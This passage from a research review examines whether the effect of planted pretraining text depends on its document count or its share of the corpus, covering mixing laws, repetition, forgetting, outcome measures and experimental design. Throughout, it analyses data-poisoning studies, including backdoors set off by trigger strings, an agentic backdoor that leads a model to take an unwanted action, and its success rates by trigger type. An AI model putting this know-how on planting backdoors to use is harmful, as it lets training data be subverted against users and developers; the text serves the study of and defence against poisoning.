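All these laws assume that a source has enough text to fill its share without repetition. In their three-source experiment, Ye and colleagues excluded mixes that would exhaust a source, and Shukor and colleagues list the assumption of unlimited data as a limitation. A high-quality source is often small, so in a long training run the model has to train on it several times.

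Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, show how badly this can mislead a small experiment. They mixed WikiText, about 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles, with a much larger collection of web pages called FineWeb. For a training run of D tokens and a source of n tokens with share r,

repetitions = r × D / n

At a share of 15%, a full run of 3.74 billion tokens goes through WikiText about 4.8 times. A trial run of 232 million tokens at the same share covers less than a third of it, so it involves no repetition.

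Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.17-billion-parameter model on mixes of WikiText and web pages, with many different shares of WikiText, and measured its loss on held-out WikiText. In the short trial, the best mix was 100% WikiText, which meant only about two passes through the articles. In the full run, where that mix would have meant 32 passes, the best mix was 15% WikiText and 85% web pages.

Their remedy is to shrink the small source along with the run. A trial one sixteenth as long uses one sixteenth of WikiText, so each remaining article repeats as often as it would in the full run. With this change, the same short trial came within 10 percentage points of the best mix, where it had previously missed by 85. For a second small source, abstracts of medical papers from PubMed, the error was 15 points with the change and 70 without it.

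In the smallest model, of 30 million parameters, the remedy made the prediction worse, raising the error from 25 points to 55. This model did best with about 24 passes through WikiText, and a sixteenth of the articles contained too little distinct text for it to learn from. In the largest model, fitting a trend through three or four ordinary trials of increasing length was eventually more accurate than the remedy, but those trials used 44% to 94% as many tokens as the full run. With both small sources in the mix, a single short trial was no longer enough.

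The full runs also show directly that the best mix can depend on model size. With the amount of training fixed, the best share of WikiText was about 75% for 30 million parameters, 35% for 124 million and 15% for both 757 million and 1.17 billion. The exact values are less certain than this trend because most settings had only one run and, for the largest model, a share of 20% was not significantly worse than 15%.

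Changing the exponential law's parameters would not make it fit these results, because for two sources and one kind of test text, the law predicts that loss either keeps falling or keeps rising as a source's share grows. Zhou and colleagues found a U-shaped curve for loss on WikiText alone, with the minimum at a 15% share. More WikiText helped at first, but beyond 15% the harm from extra repetition and from losing varied web text outweighed the benefit.

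Two other studies include repetition in their laws. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models and found that a scarce source can be reused 15 to 20 times when it is mixed with plenty of general text. The best number of repetitions depends on the size of the source, the computing budget and the model. In their law, tokens lose value as they are repeated, and general text helps prevent overfitting, where a model memorizes its training data and does worse on new text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) uses one power law for the training loss, which falls with repetition, and another for the gap between training and test loss, which grows. The test loss, which is the sum of the two, can therefore fall and then rise, a pattern that earlier mixing laws could not represent.

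### Why these laws miss a few hundred documents

A mixing law can help plan a dose-response experiment because it estimates what the displaced text would have contributed. Suppose the team in the worked example replaces only web pages, using planted text that teaches the model nothing about web pages. Near the best mix, a dose of 1% would raise the loss on web pages by about 0.005, and 10% would raise it by about 0.06. Ye and colleagues used their law for a similar purpose when they continued training a 70-million-parameter model on added Python code. The law correctly predicted the largest share of code that would leave the model's loss on its original training data unchanged.

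For rare documents, the predicted change is too small to detect. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues planted made up 0.00016% of their largest corpus. In the worked example, displacing that share of web pages raises the predicted loss by less than 0.000001. The smallest test error that Ye and colleagues reported for their formula was about 9,000 times as large as that increase. Shukor and colleagues fitted their laws to mixtures in which every source had a share of at least 10%, so applying those laws to such a small dose would mean extrapolating far below the shares they measured.

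A backdoor that works every time can leave average validation loss unchanged, because ordinary validation text doesn't contain the trigger. Measuring average loss more precisely would not solve this problem. Even large doses can change behaviour without much effect on loss, as in the experiment with 4chan posts.

An experimenter could treat prompts with the trigger as a separate kind of test text and fit a law to the loss on those alone, but no choice of c, k and t would produce the S-shaped curve that Souly and colleagues measured. The exponential formula changes fastest at a dose of zero and then gradually levels off.

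A threshold in behaviour can also appear while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a planted action is ten tokens long and the model must produce every token correctly. If the probability of each token rises from 50% to 70% and then to 90%, the loss per token falls from 0.69 to 0.36 and then to 0.11, in two fairly similar steps. The chance of completing the action rises from 0.1% to 2.8% and then to 35%.

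## When the count decides and when the share does

A mixing law predicts loss from each source's share of the training data, while the number of poisoned documents predicted whether a backdoor appeared. The table compares nine experiments, one for each kind of planted text described so far. The last column shows whether the effect followed the number of target documents or their share of the data.

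| Study and planted text | Held constant | Doses | Other training text | Measured effect | What predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: passages and biographies | Model size, number of copies | 0 to 256 copies | 100 or 500 billion tokens | Memorization | Not the count alone; weaker in the larger corpus |
| Gu and colleagues: invented biographies | Model size, repetitions | 20% to 80% | 3 to 51 billion tokens | Recall of facts | Share |
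| Graf and colleagues: preference for a company | Share, tokens per parameter | 0.001% to 0.1% | 2.6 to 52 billion tokens | Shift in preference | Count fits better, but model size also varied |
| Souly and colleagues: gibberish after a trigger | Number of documents | 100 to 500 documents | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Rise in perplexity | Count |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*: unwanted action | Corpus size | 2,500 to about 500,000 documents | 100 billion tokens | Success rate after post-training | Not separated |
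| Tice and colleagues: documents about AI behaviour | Model size, length of training | 0 or about 1% | About 550 billion tokens | Misalignment rate | Not separated |
| *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*: documents about an invented job | Share (half of the stage) | 1 million to 1 billion tokens | As many tokens as the dose | Choices that follow the charter | Amount of text; share never varied |
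| *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*: forum posts | Amount of clean text | 0% to 25% | About 20 billion tokens | Toxicity | Not separated |
| Ye and colleagues: code | Length of training | 25% to 75% | 7.5 to 22.5 billion tokens | Loss | Not separated |

Only three of these experiments added clean text while holding the model and the number of target documents constant, and their results conflict. In the two smaller models of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents worked in every corpus. But a fourfold dilution eliminated the recall that Gu and colleagues measured, and in Hubble, models memorized the same copies less well when the corpus was five times as large. Wei and colleagues say the Hubble result extends a finding by Bordt and colleagues that a larger corpus reduces the effect of test questions that leak into the training data.

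Four explanations could reconcile these results. A measure that jumps from failure to success may hide a gradual loss, larger models may need fewer examples, clean text may compete with only some kinds of planted text, and models may forget different things at different speeds.

### Floors and plateaus

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments hardly overlap in dose. The largest model of Souly and colleagues, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, or about one per billion tokens. The closest match in Hubble is the 8-billion-parameter model that trained on 256 copies in 500 billion tokens, or about one per 2 billion. Both doses had an effect. In the first model, the trigger produced gibberish, and in the second, an outsider could perfectly separate the planted texts from the omitted ones.

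Hubble's dilution shows up mostly at lower counts. One hundred poisoned documents failed in every corpus, so there was no backdoor effect for added clean text to weaken. At 500 documents the effect had levelled off in every corpus, so a moderate weakening would also be hard to see. Memorization has a wider range of intermediate values, especially with a sensitive measure. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues found a significant difference in loss at 4 copies, but a test of exact reproduction detected no effect until 16.

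A plateau in the success rate can hide much of the effect of dataset size, as the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama fine-tuning runs shows. It gives these success rates for two dataset sizes.

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 examples in total | 100,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

With 10 poisoned examples, the larger dataset cuts the success rate by almost two thirds, but with 50 it makes almost no difference. The formula only summarizes the runs, and its values at the low end are the least certain, but it suggests that clean data does weaken this backdoor and that the effect is visible only on the steep part of the curve.

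The effect weakens far too little for the share to decide the outcome, since the number of examples needed for an 80% success rate hardly changes. A plateau doesn't explain why this threshold moves so little, though it can make a nearly constant threshold look exactly constant.

### Larger models

Larger models could explain much of why the number of documents needed stays flat across the main series of Souly and colleagues, in which parameters and data both grow about 22-fold. In Hubble, eight times the parameters roughly made up for having a quarter as many copies. If the same ratio held over a 22-fold increase in size, the largest model would need about one eighth as many documents as the smallest. If only the documents' share of the data mattered, the larger dataset would raise the requirement 22-fold. Together, the two effects would raise it by a factor of about 2.8. With doses of 100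 and 250 documents, the experiment can rule out an increase of more than 2.5-fold, so it would only just have detected this.

The estimate applies one rough comparison of memorized passages to a different behaviour, but other evidence points the same way. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset paper on how models memorize text and acquire knowledge, reviews earlier work and finds that larger models consistently memorize more, and can do so after fewer repetitions. Souly and colleagues cite a study by Bowen and colleagues that found larger models more susceptible to poisoning. They consider their own results compatible with it if clean data weakens the attack at least slightly. The midtraining curves, however, gave little sign that larger models need a smaller dose.

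However, the results conflict even when the model stays the same, as it did in the fine-tuning runs and in the dilution runs of Gu and colleagues. Model size cannot explain that conflict, so the cause must be something about the planted text or the way models learn it.

### Clean text that competes with the planted text

A trigger is usually a string that occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so clean text never teaches the model a different response to it. An ordinary fact shares its names and sentence patterns with many other pages. The regression model in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, where each training example carries information about a single weight, can make this difference precise. Suppose that all examples have the same size, that planted examples teach a weight the value 1 and that clean examples teach it the value 0. The paper's formula then reduces to

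learned value = N / (N + C + R × D)

where N is the number of planted examples that inform the weight and C the number of clean examples that inform the same weight. D is the total number of training examples, and R is the strength of a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. This is a saturating curve in N, and the planted examples reach half of their full effect when N equals C + R × D.

Without the penalty, a unique trigger has C = 0, so even one planted example gives a learned value of 1, however large the corpus is. If one clean example in 100,000 informs the same weight, 250 planted examples give a learned value of 0.71 in a corpus of 10 million examples and 0.11 in a corpus of 200 million. The learned value therefore depends on the planted share of the examples that inform the same weight, which can be 100% even when the planted share of the corpus is tiny. With a penalty, R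 × D grows with the corpus, so the learned value gradually falls even for a unique trigger.

Language models are much more complicated, but some results fit this account well. A small amount of text that bears on the planted behaviour can affect it more than a huge amount of unrelated text. Souly and colleagues found that about 100 directly opposing examples largely suppressed a backdoor that far more unrelated examples had hardly affected. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, 164 such examples outweighed the midtraining documents.

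Dilution can weaken even unique planted text, though. It weakened biographies of invented people, whose birthplaces no web page contradicts, and Hubble's templated biographies, each of which contains a random identifier that occurs nowhere else. Gu and colleagues explain that web text competes with the biographies for the model's capacity, even without contradicting them. A backdoor takes up little capacity because all 250 documents teach a single rule, while their model had to store 320,000 separate biographies.

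That argument works less well for Hubble, where planted text made up less than 0.1% of the corpus and the larger model had 8 billion parameters. Its passages may face another kind of competition, because they consist of ordinary words that clean text constantly trains the model to continue in other ways. To reproduce a passage, the model has to learn exceptions at many positions, while the gibberish backdoor requires only one change of behaviour after one string. Hubble was not designed to test this explanation, so it remains a plausible guess.

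The two triggers in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* allow a more direct check on whether a unique trigger is easier to plant. Trigger A was a file path containing a company's name, which could turn up in normal use, while Trigger B was a string that does not occur in ordinary text. In the largest model, the final rate was 92.7% for the file path and only 10.5% for the rare string. Moving the rare string from a block of text attached to the user's task to a random position in the task itself raised its rate only to 12.5%.

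So a rare trigger has no general advantage. However, the comparison used only one corpus size, so it does not show which trigger would lose more if the corpus grew. Ordinary file paths containing the company's name may be so rare on the web that clean text hardly competed with trigger A either.

### How fast a model forgets

Adding clean text also gives the model more time to forget between one target document and the next. If it forgets little, the gains add up and the count matters. If it forgets most of each gain before the next target document, repetition helps only when those documents are close together, which depends on their share of the training data.

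Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, measured how quickly a model forgets ordinary web text. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens without repetition, at a constant learning rate. At saved checkpoints, they compared the loss on text from earlier in training with the average loss on text the model had never trained on. The difference is the advantage that remains from seeing a text once.

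This advantage was largest for text the model had seen about 150 million tokens earlier, and it faded mostly between 1 and 5 billion tokens. The curves were nearly identical for checkpoints taken after 20 billion and 500 billion tokens of training, so training a model of the same size for longer did not slow its forgetting.

Zuo and colleagues also tested whether forgotten text becomes useful again. They trained models repeatedly on the same data in a fixed order, so every text repeated after the same interval. With short intervals, the models soon overfitted. With an interval of 4 billion tokens, the loss on new text fell about as fast as it did with fresh data. This agrees with the first measurement, since a model can learn almost as much from text it has mostly forgotten as from text it has never seen.

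### A toy model of learning and forgetting

A simple calculation, meant as an illustration and not a fitted law, shows how the speed of forgetting can turn a rule about counts into a rule about shares. Suppose each encounter with a target document adds one unit of memory, which then decays exponentially at a rate b per training token. After 1/b tokens, about 37% of the unit remains.

If N encounters are evenly spaced through D tokens, with the last one at the very end, the gap between them is D/N. The last encounter still contributes a full unit, the one before it exp(−bD/N), the one before that exp(−2bD/N), and so on. The sum of this series is

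memory at the end = (1 − exp(−bD)) / (1 − exp(−bD/N))

When forgetting is slow enough that bD is much smaller than 1, the model retains nearly everything. The result is close to N, so only the count matters. When bD is large but little fades within a single gap, the result is close to N/(bD). Doubling the corpus while holding N fixed then halves the result, so the outcome depends on the share. When the gaps are so long that each memory fades before the next encounter, the result approaches 1 regardless of the number of documents.

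The table applies the formula to the poisoning experiment and to Hubble's highest dose. The last row uses a value within the range that Zuo and colleagues measured.

| 1/b in tokens | 250 documents in 12 billion tokens | 250 documents in 260 billion tokens | 256 copies in 100 billion tokens | 256 copies in 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 billion | 249 | 220 | 244 | 202 |
| 100 billion | 236 | 89 | 162 | 51 |
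| 10 billion | 146 | 10 | 26 | 6 |
| 3 billion | 62 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

When 1/b is 1,000 billion tokens, increasing the data from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens reduces the memory by only about a tenth, and an experimenter would conclude that the count decides. When 1/b is 10 billion, the same increase reduces it by more than 90%. The two rows differ only in how long the effect of the planted documents lasts.

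The poisoning results put an upper limit on the rate of forgetting. In the 600-million-parameter model, 100 poisoned documents failed among 6 billion training tokens, and 250 succeeded among 24 billion. If success requires a fixed amount of memory, the 250 documents must have left more memory than the 100. Under the formula, this is possible only if 1/b is above about 6 billion tokens. The same comparison for the 2-billion-parameter model, with 20 billion and 80 billion tokens, requires 1/b to be above about 21 billion.

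Both limits exceed the range that Zuo and colleagues found. Their model was much smaller, and they measured the average loss on web pages that it had trained on once. The comparison can't separate two possible explanations: larger models may forget more slowly, or models of any size may retain a simple response to a trigger for longer than the details of a web page. The difference between the two limits also doesn't show that the 2-billion-parameter model forgot more slowly, because the limit rises automatically when the experiment uses larger corpora.

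### What the toy model leaves out

Measured forgetting is roughly logarithmic rather than exponential, both for invented facts and for the backdoor of Souly and colleagues. A logarithmic decline is fast at first and then very slow, so an exponential that matches the early losses overestimates how much is forgotten over a long run, and no single value of b describes both the early and late decline well.

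The formula also treats clean text only as a delay. It leaves out competition for capacity and opposing examples, and it can't reproduce the cases where Clarke and colleagues strengthened a planted trait by adding clean data. It also assumes that every encounter with a planted document adds the same amount, whatever the model learned before. But when Souly and colleagues placed all the poisoned examples at the end of Llama fine-tuning, the attack needed more of them after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Forgetting can't be the cause, because hardly any clean training followed the poison. They have no firm explanation, but suspect that the earlier clean training left the model in a state where the backdoor was harder to learn.

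The formula's most important omission is model size, which could enter it in two ways. A larger model may gain more than one unit from each encounter, as Chang and colleagues observed for invented facts. It may also forget more slowly. The memory left by N documents depends on the corpus only through the product bD, and in a Chinchilla-optimal series, D grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If 1/b grew in the same proportion, bD would be equal for every model, and 250 documents would leave the same memory at every size, even with fast forgetting.

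An experimenter would then find the same count across the series, although adding data to any one of the models would still weaken the effect. Chang and colleagues extrapolate from their measurements that the gain from a fact lasts about 2.4 times as long in a model with seven times the parameters. Slower forgetting on this scale would offset only part of the dilution in a Chinchilla-optimal series. For the count to stay constant, larger gains per encounter would have to offset the rest.

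## How units, placement and outcome measures change the curve

These experiments may disagree partly because researchers designed and measured them differently. A dose can look large or small depending on its unit, and a curve can look gradual or abrupt depending on how researchers score the model.

### Documents, tokens and repetitions

In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's Chinchilla-optimal corpus. Bordt and Pawelczyk estimate that a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed about the same share, 0.003%, to learn the facts in one invented text. But this model's corpus had 210 billion tokens, compared with 12 billion for Souly and colleagues' smallest model, so the share was about 6.5 million tokens, roughly 15 times as many as in the 250 documents.

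Bordt and Pawelczyk obtained their estimate by reversing the usual design, setting a target for the effect and letting the dose vary. They took four texts from Chang and colleagues' set of invented facts and had a language model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability that the model assigned to the answers to test questions. The program planted more paraphrases in the next 1,000 steps if this probability was below a steadily rising target, and fewer if it was above. The finished model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The estimate is rough because the amount planted per 1,000 steps swung between about 0.1 million and 0.8 million tokens, and the same effect might have required less text if the supply had been steadier.

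Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Each document in the gibberish experiments consists of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens from the vocabulary of an OpenAI tokenizer. Documents built this way should average fewer than 800 tokens, but Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680, probably because the models' own tokenizer splits the gibberish into more pieces.

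For repeated text, the right unit of dose depends on how far the effect spreads beyond each text. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted benchmark questions with their answers. They repeated 8,000 questions 4 times each, 5,000 questions 12 times, 2,000 questions 36 times and another 2,000 questions 144 times. If the model memorizes each question separately, the highest dose is 144 copies. If it also learns something general from them, such as the style of the questions, the dose for that effect is all 452,000 planted copies.

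The document count also depends on how the text is divided. In the same training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk planted some news articles whole and others as seven separate paragraphs. Splitting an article this way multiplies the number of documents by seven but leaves the number of tokens unchanged. They have not reported whether the splitting changed what the model learned.

### What the zero-dose run trains on instead

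When target text replaces ordinary text, the difference from the zero-dose run includes the effect of losing the ordinary text. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of single planted examples, separates this effect from that of the target text. Each planted passage has 194 tokens and is part of a fixed 1,024-token block that replaces one of the 256 sequences in a batch. A run with the block differs from the unmodified run across that whole sequence, of which the passage is only 194 tokens.

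The researchers isolate the passage's effect by comparing runs that contain the same block with different passages. One passage is about Jimmie Nicol, whose name occurs four times in the corpus, and another is about an invented person. The researchers match these two passages by how much each changes the batch's gradient, which determines the parameter update. The changes differ by only 0.14%, so a larger initial update can't explain why a model learns one passage better.

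Editing existing documents disturbs the corpus even less. In a study of gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention particular professions, which left the subject and almost all the words unchanged.

The choice of control matters more at high doses. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* kept the length of training constant, so the controls trained on twice as much general text as the charter models. The 4chan experiment kept the amount of clean text constant, so the highest-dose model trained on 28% more text in total.

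The kind of clean text can also matter. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) describes 320 training runs that vary both the general text and the number of repetitions. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to the target documents and paired each similar document with a dissimilar one that matched it in length, variety of words and internal repetition. In another version, they kept the same documents and changed only the names of people and things, using the forms common in the target text. Such controls could help test whether clean text weakens a planted effect by competing with it or only by spacing out the target documents.

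### Placement and the time of the test

Inserting target documents late in training strengthened the effect in several experiments, and packing many of them into one batch made each document less effective. Spreading the documents randomly throughout the run avoids both extremes, but the result still depends on when the experimenters test the model.

Bordt and Pawelczyk measured how the effect of a batch changes after training by replacing entire batches with other ordinary text. The model's loss on a replacement batch was lowest about 25 steps after training on it. The researchers suspect that this delay comes from momentum, which carries part of each update into later ones. The loss then rose towards that of a model that had never trained on the batch. Testing immediately after the last target document would therefore slightly underestimate the peak effect and greatly overestimate what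 remains at the end of a long run.

They also planted a separate group of benchmark questions early in the run, between about 30 billion and 60 billion tokens. The model forgot much of what it gained from them, but questions repeated 144 times still had a detectable effect about 150 billion tokens later. The experiment repeats one from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), which found that individual examples can matter in Chinchilla-optimal training but may not in the much longer runs used to train many recent models. Testing only before post-training can also mislead, since some planted behaviours appear only afterwards.

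### Scores and cut-offs

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a pass-or-fail test can turn gradual progress into an apparent jump. If Z is a continuous score and τ is the score needed to pass, the test reports

pass rate = probability that Z > τ

Suppose a model's average score rises by 10 points each time the dose doubles, and scores on individual prompts are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 5. With a pass mark of 25, the results are as follows.

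| Documents | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 20 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 84% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 99.9% |

The average score rises in equal steps, while the pass rate appears to have a threshold between 500 and 1,000 documents. A cut-off can also hide differences above it. For example, perplexity increases of 240 and 400 count the same under Souly and colleagues' cut-off of 50.

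Researchers have similarly debated why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that these jumps come from discontinuous or nonlinear measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes this for two multiple-choice tests. Accuracy and two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), all began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Continuous measures therefore help reveal gradual effects, but they don't remove every threshold.

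Differences between random seeds can also produce a jump. In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, researchers reset the last layers of a 500-million-parameter model and retrained 80 copies on each of several mixes of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% questions, most copies scored near zero because they did not give answers in the required format. With 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The split at 10% remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. Someone who trained only one copy at each dose could have placed the threshold on either side of 10%.

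### The spacing of doses

Two neighbouring test doses show only that a threshold lies somewhere between them. For one backdoor, Hu and colleagues left a 2,000-fold range, from 250 documents to about 500,000. Testing the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, here about 11,000 documents, and repeating on whichever half contains the threshold narrows such a range in the fewest runs. Four runs would reduce it to a factor of about 1.6. However, each run must wait for the previous result, and one unlucky seed could lead a team to search the wrong half. Doubling the dose from 250 upwards would take about ten intermediate runs, but a team could train them at the same time and would see the shape of the whole curve.

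### Many doses in a single run

Bordt and Pawelczyk avoided most of this computation by assigning different items to different doses in the same run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B from scratch with its original initial parameters and data order, changing 1.8% of the tokens, and used the existing model as the baseline. The run took 15 days on eight GPUs. Five of its ten experiments reproduced earlier findings.

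The benchmark experiment alone gives a curve with five doses, including a zero dose from the 10,000 questions that the researchers left out. The model's advantage on planted questions rose from about 1 percentage point with 4 repetitions to 19 points with 144. To make canaries, the researchers added unusual tokens to the ends of conversations, and they planted groups of 4,000 conversations 1, 4 or 16 times. Sixteen copies of a canary made from a rare token doubled the measured privacy risk compared with one copy. Canaries made from random tokens, or from tokens to which the model assigned low probability, leaked significantly only at 16 copies.

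Experiments can share a run only if they don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk define experiments as independent if the distribution of each one's outcome is the same whichever others are present. To check this, they train a checkpoint for 100 steps with one experiment's text making up about 1% of the data, then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this for each experiment. In the resulting table, each row is an experiment's text and each column is an outcome, so large values off the diagonal indicate interference. A final row shows the effect of planting all the texts together.

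The test for interference between experiments was checked on benchmarks with overlapping content. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so the test can detect interference. It detected no significant effects between the planted experiments. The models trained with and without the experiments also performed almost equally on questions that no experiment had planted (55.15% and 55.51%, respectively).

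The test may miss interactions that take more than a hundred steps to develop, and the table doesn't cover every combination of experiments. The test also can't assess an experiment that removes text from the whole run, because the checkpoint has already trained on that text. For Hubble, Wei and colleagues used a check that needed more compute. They trained three more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, planting only one kind of material in each: copyright, privacy or benchmark. Each model matched the one trained with all three kinds when tested on its own kind.

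Random assignment can still produce unequal groups. Among the benchmark questions planted early, Bordt and Pawelczyk found a lasting effect for 4 repetitions but none for 12 or 36, and they suspect that the groups differed from the start. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reduces this problem by pairing documents of similar length that a checkpoint predicts about equally well. It then plants one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, and uses the other as the zero-dose control.

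Facts and canaries suit this design, but a general disposition has no separate items to assign. If a single run contains one set of 250 documents about cautious AI systems and another set of 2,000, the model trains on all 2,250, and its behaviour can't be attributed to one set or the other. Backdoors are an intermediate case, because each can have its own trigger. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted one at 0.1% and another at 0.01% in the same run. They recommend the method for outcomes that respond strongly to small changes in the data, and advise care when two experiments target similar behaviour.

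### A grid that separates count from share

Suppose a team wants to plant a general disposition and writes 2,000 different 500-token documents about AI assistants that ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. It trains a separate 1-billion-parameter model for each combination of dose (0, 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 documents) and training length (10, 20 or 40 billion tokens), for a total of 15 runs and 350 billion training tokens. The documents replace ordinary text at random positions, so the length of training doesn't depend on the dose. They make up the following shares of the training data.

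| Documents | 10 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens | 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 0.00125% | 0.000625% | 0.00031% |
| 500 | 0.0025% | 0.00125% | 0.000625% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.0025% | 0.00125% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.0025% |

The number of planted documents is constant along each row, and their share of the training data is constant along the diagonals, such as the one from 500 documents in 10 billion tokens to 2,000 in 40 billion.

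The team scores each model by how strongly it prefers asking a question to guessing, on ambiguous requests that none of the planted documents describe. It then subtracts the score of the zero-dose model trained on the same amount of text, because longer training alone might change the preference. Suppose that in the 20-billion-token corpus, 250 planted documents produce an effect of 5 points, and each doubling of that number adds another 5 points. The next table gives the predicted effect, first if it depends on the number of planted documents and then if it depends on their share of the corpus.

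| Documents | 10 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens | 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 / 10 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 0 |
| 500 | 10 / 15 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 5 |
| 1,000 | 15 / 20 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 10 |
| 2,000 | 20 / 25 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 15 |

If the count decides, the effect is the same all along a row. If the share decides, it falls by 5 points with each doubling of the corpus, and the three cells with a share of 0.0025% all show 15 points. The real result may lie between the two, so the team can fit

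effect = constant + b × log₂(documents) − c × log₂(training tokens)

A value of c near 0 supports measuring the dose as a count, and a value near b supports measuring it as a share. The ratio c/b is the exponent a from the earlier calculation of how the required number of documents grows with corpus size. If b is 5 and c is 2, the exponent is 0.4, and a corpus ten times as large needs about 2.5 times as many documents.

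Random variation between runs limits how precisely the team can estimate c. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of c is about 2.4, which is barely small enough to distinguish 0 from 5. Most of this uncertainty comes from the zero-dose models, because an error in one of them shifts all four effects in its column. Training three more zero-dose models for each corpus would bring the total to 24 runs and reduce the standard error to 1.5. Repeating the whole grid would bring the total to 30 runs and reduce the standard error only to 1.7.

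A pass-or-fail measure would waste much of the grid. Suppose that in 20 billion tokens the behaviour is absent with 500 documents and present with 1,000. The two hypotheses then make different predictions for only two of the twelve cells with planted documents: 500 documents in 10 billion tokens and 1,000 in 40 billion. With the continuous score, they make different predictions for eight.

The grid also fails if every dose is on the plateau, because every row is then flat whichever hypothesis is true. The team should train the 20-billion-token models first and choose new doses if their scores do not rise with the number of documents.
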